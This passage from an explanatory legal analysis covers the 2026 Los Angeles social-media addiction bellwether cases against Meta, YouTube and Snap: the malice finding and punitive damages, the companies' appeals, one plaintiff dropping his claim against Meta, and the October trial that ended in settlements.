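Kuhl's finding that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard" for minors closely follows the legal definition of malice. The emails about the cosmetic-surgery filters could support the finding, because executives discussed a risk and then accepted it.

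Kuhl's quoted finding on YouTube was only that it had put profits ahead of minors' safety, which is not enough for malice unless the company also knew of the danger. KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reported the argument by YouTube's lawyers that nothing at trial showed it knew. Kuhl rejected this, but it is probably YouTube's best factual argument. The appeals judges must account for the higher standard of proof by asking whether a reasonable jury could have found malice highly probable.

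Kuhl also could have reduced the punitive damages but did not. The US Supreme Court has suggested that few punitive awards should reach ten times the compensation. The punitive damages here equal the compensation, so the companies are unlikely to succeed in arguing that they are too large.

### The appeals

Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube filed on 13 July. A notice only starts the appeal process, which can be lengthy, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The companies were still appealing at the end of October, when ABC News published *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026).

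Appeals judges also check whether substantial evidence supports the verdict, and they do not hear witnesses again, so the companies will find it hard to win by arguing that K.G.M.'s family caused her problems. They have a better chance on questions of law, such as Section 230, which the appeals court decides afresh. A reversal on Section 230 would end or narrow the case, but it would not show that the jurors misjudged the evidence.

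### A second plaintiff drops his claim against Meta

The next bellwether plaintiff was R.K.C., a minor from Florida. He settled with Google, TikTok and Snap on confidential terms, but Meta refused to settle. On 22 July, days before jury selection, he dropped his claim against Meta without receiving any money. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor who has criticised the K.G.M. verdict, called it "shocking" that Meta had paid nothing, since even a small payment would have spared it the cost of a trial.

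Meta's lawyers said that R.K.C. had opened his Instagram and Facebook accounts only about six months before he sued, and that he averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. If those figures are right, his case against Meta was far weaker than that of K.G.M., who had used Instagram for years before she sued.

Jessica Nall, a technology litigator at Withers, told Daily Journal that light use would not automatically defeat a claim but would make it much harder to blame a design feature. A plaintiff who spent a few minutes a day on an app might instead have to argue that something he saw there had hurt him, and the companies could then invoke Section 230. K.G.M.'s claim against YouTube had a similar weakness for her later teens, but she could point to years of childhood viewing before the surviving log began.

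We can learn almost nothing from the dismissal about Meta's internal documents or the general science, much of which R.K.C. could also have used. It suggests that such evidence is not enough to win a case when the plaintiff's own history offers little support. Nall thought his lawyers were avoiding a verdict that might have hurt the other cases.

### The October trial that ended in settlements

Kuhl had scheduled trials for three more plaintiffs, starting on 28 October. She combined two of the cases despite opposition from Meta, whose lawyer had called them "fundamentally different", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said heavy use of Snapchat and other platforms had contributed to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. They blamed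 notifications, view counts and "Snapstreaks", which count the consecutive days two friends have exchanged messages on Snapchat.

Meta and Snap raised familiar defences. Meta said K.D.B. had used TikTok far more than Instagram or Facebook, and that her personal circumstances were "a substantial factor in her struggles". The second claim, even if true, would not have been a complete defence. Snap said its app was different because it opens to a camera rather than a feed, much as YouTube tried to distance itself from Instagram.

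No jury decided whether the evidence was persuasive. TikTok and YouTube had settled, and Meta followed on 30 October, during jury selection, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported. On 2 November the plaintiffs' lawyers announced that Snap, the last remaining defendant, was settling too, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). The terms are confidential. Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been due to testify in November.

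Lanier told CBS News that he believed the jury would have found the companies' conduct "reprehensible" (*Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026). He had an interest in saying so, and the settlements only weakly support his claim. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial costs more than the plaintiff will accept, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the amounts. The K.G.M. verdict probably raised the price of settling, since both sides now knew that a Los Angeles jury could award millions.

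Goldman pointed out that settlements partly defeat the purpose of bellwether trials. Daily Journal had reported in July that another group of trials was expected in 2027. Until one of those trials reaches a verdict, the jury that split 10–2 in K.G.M.'s case is the only one in Los Angeles to have weighed this evidence.
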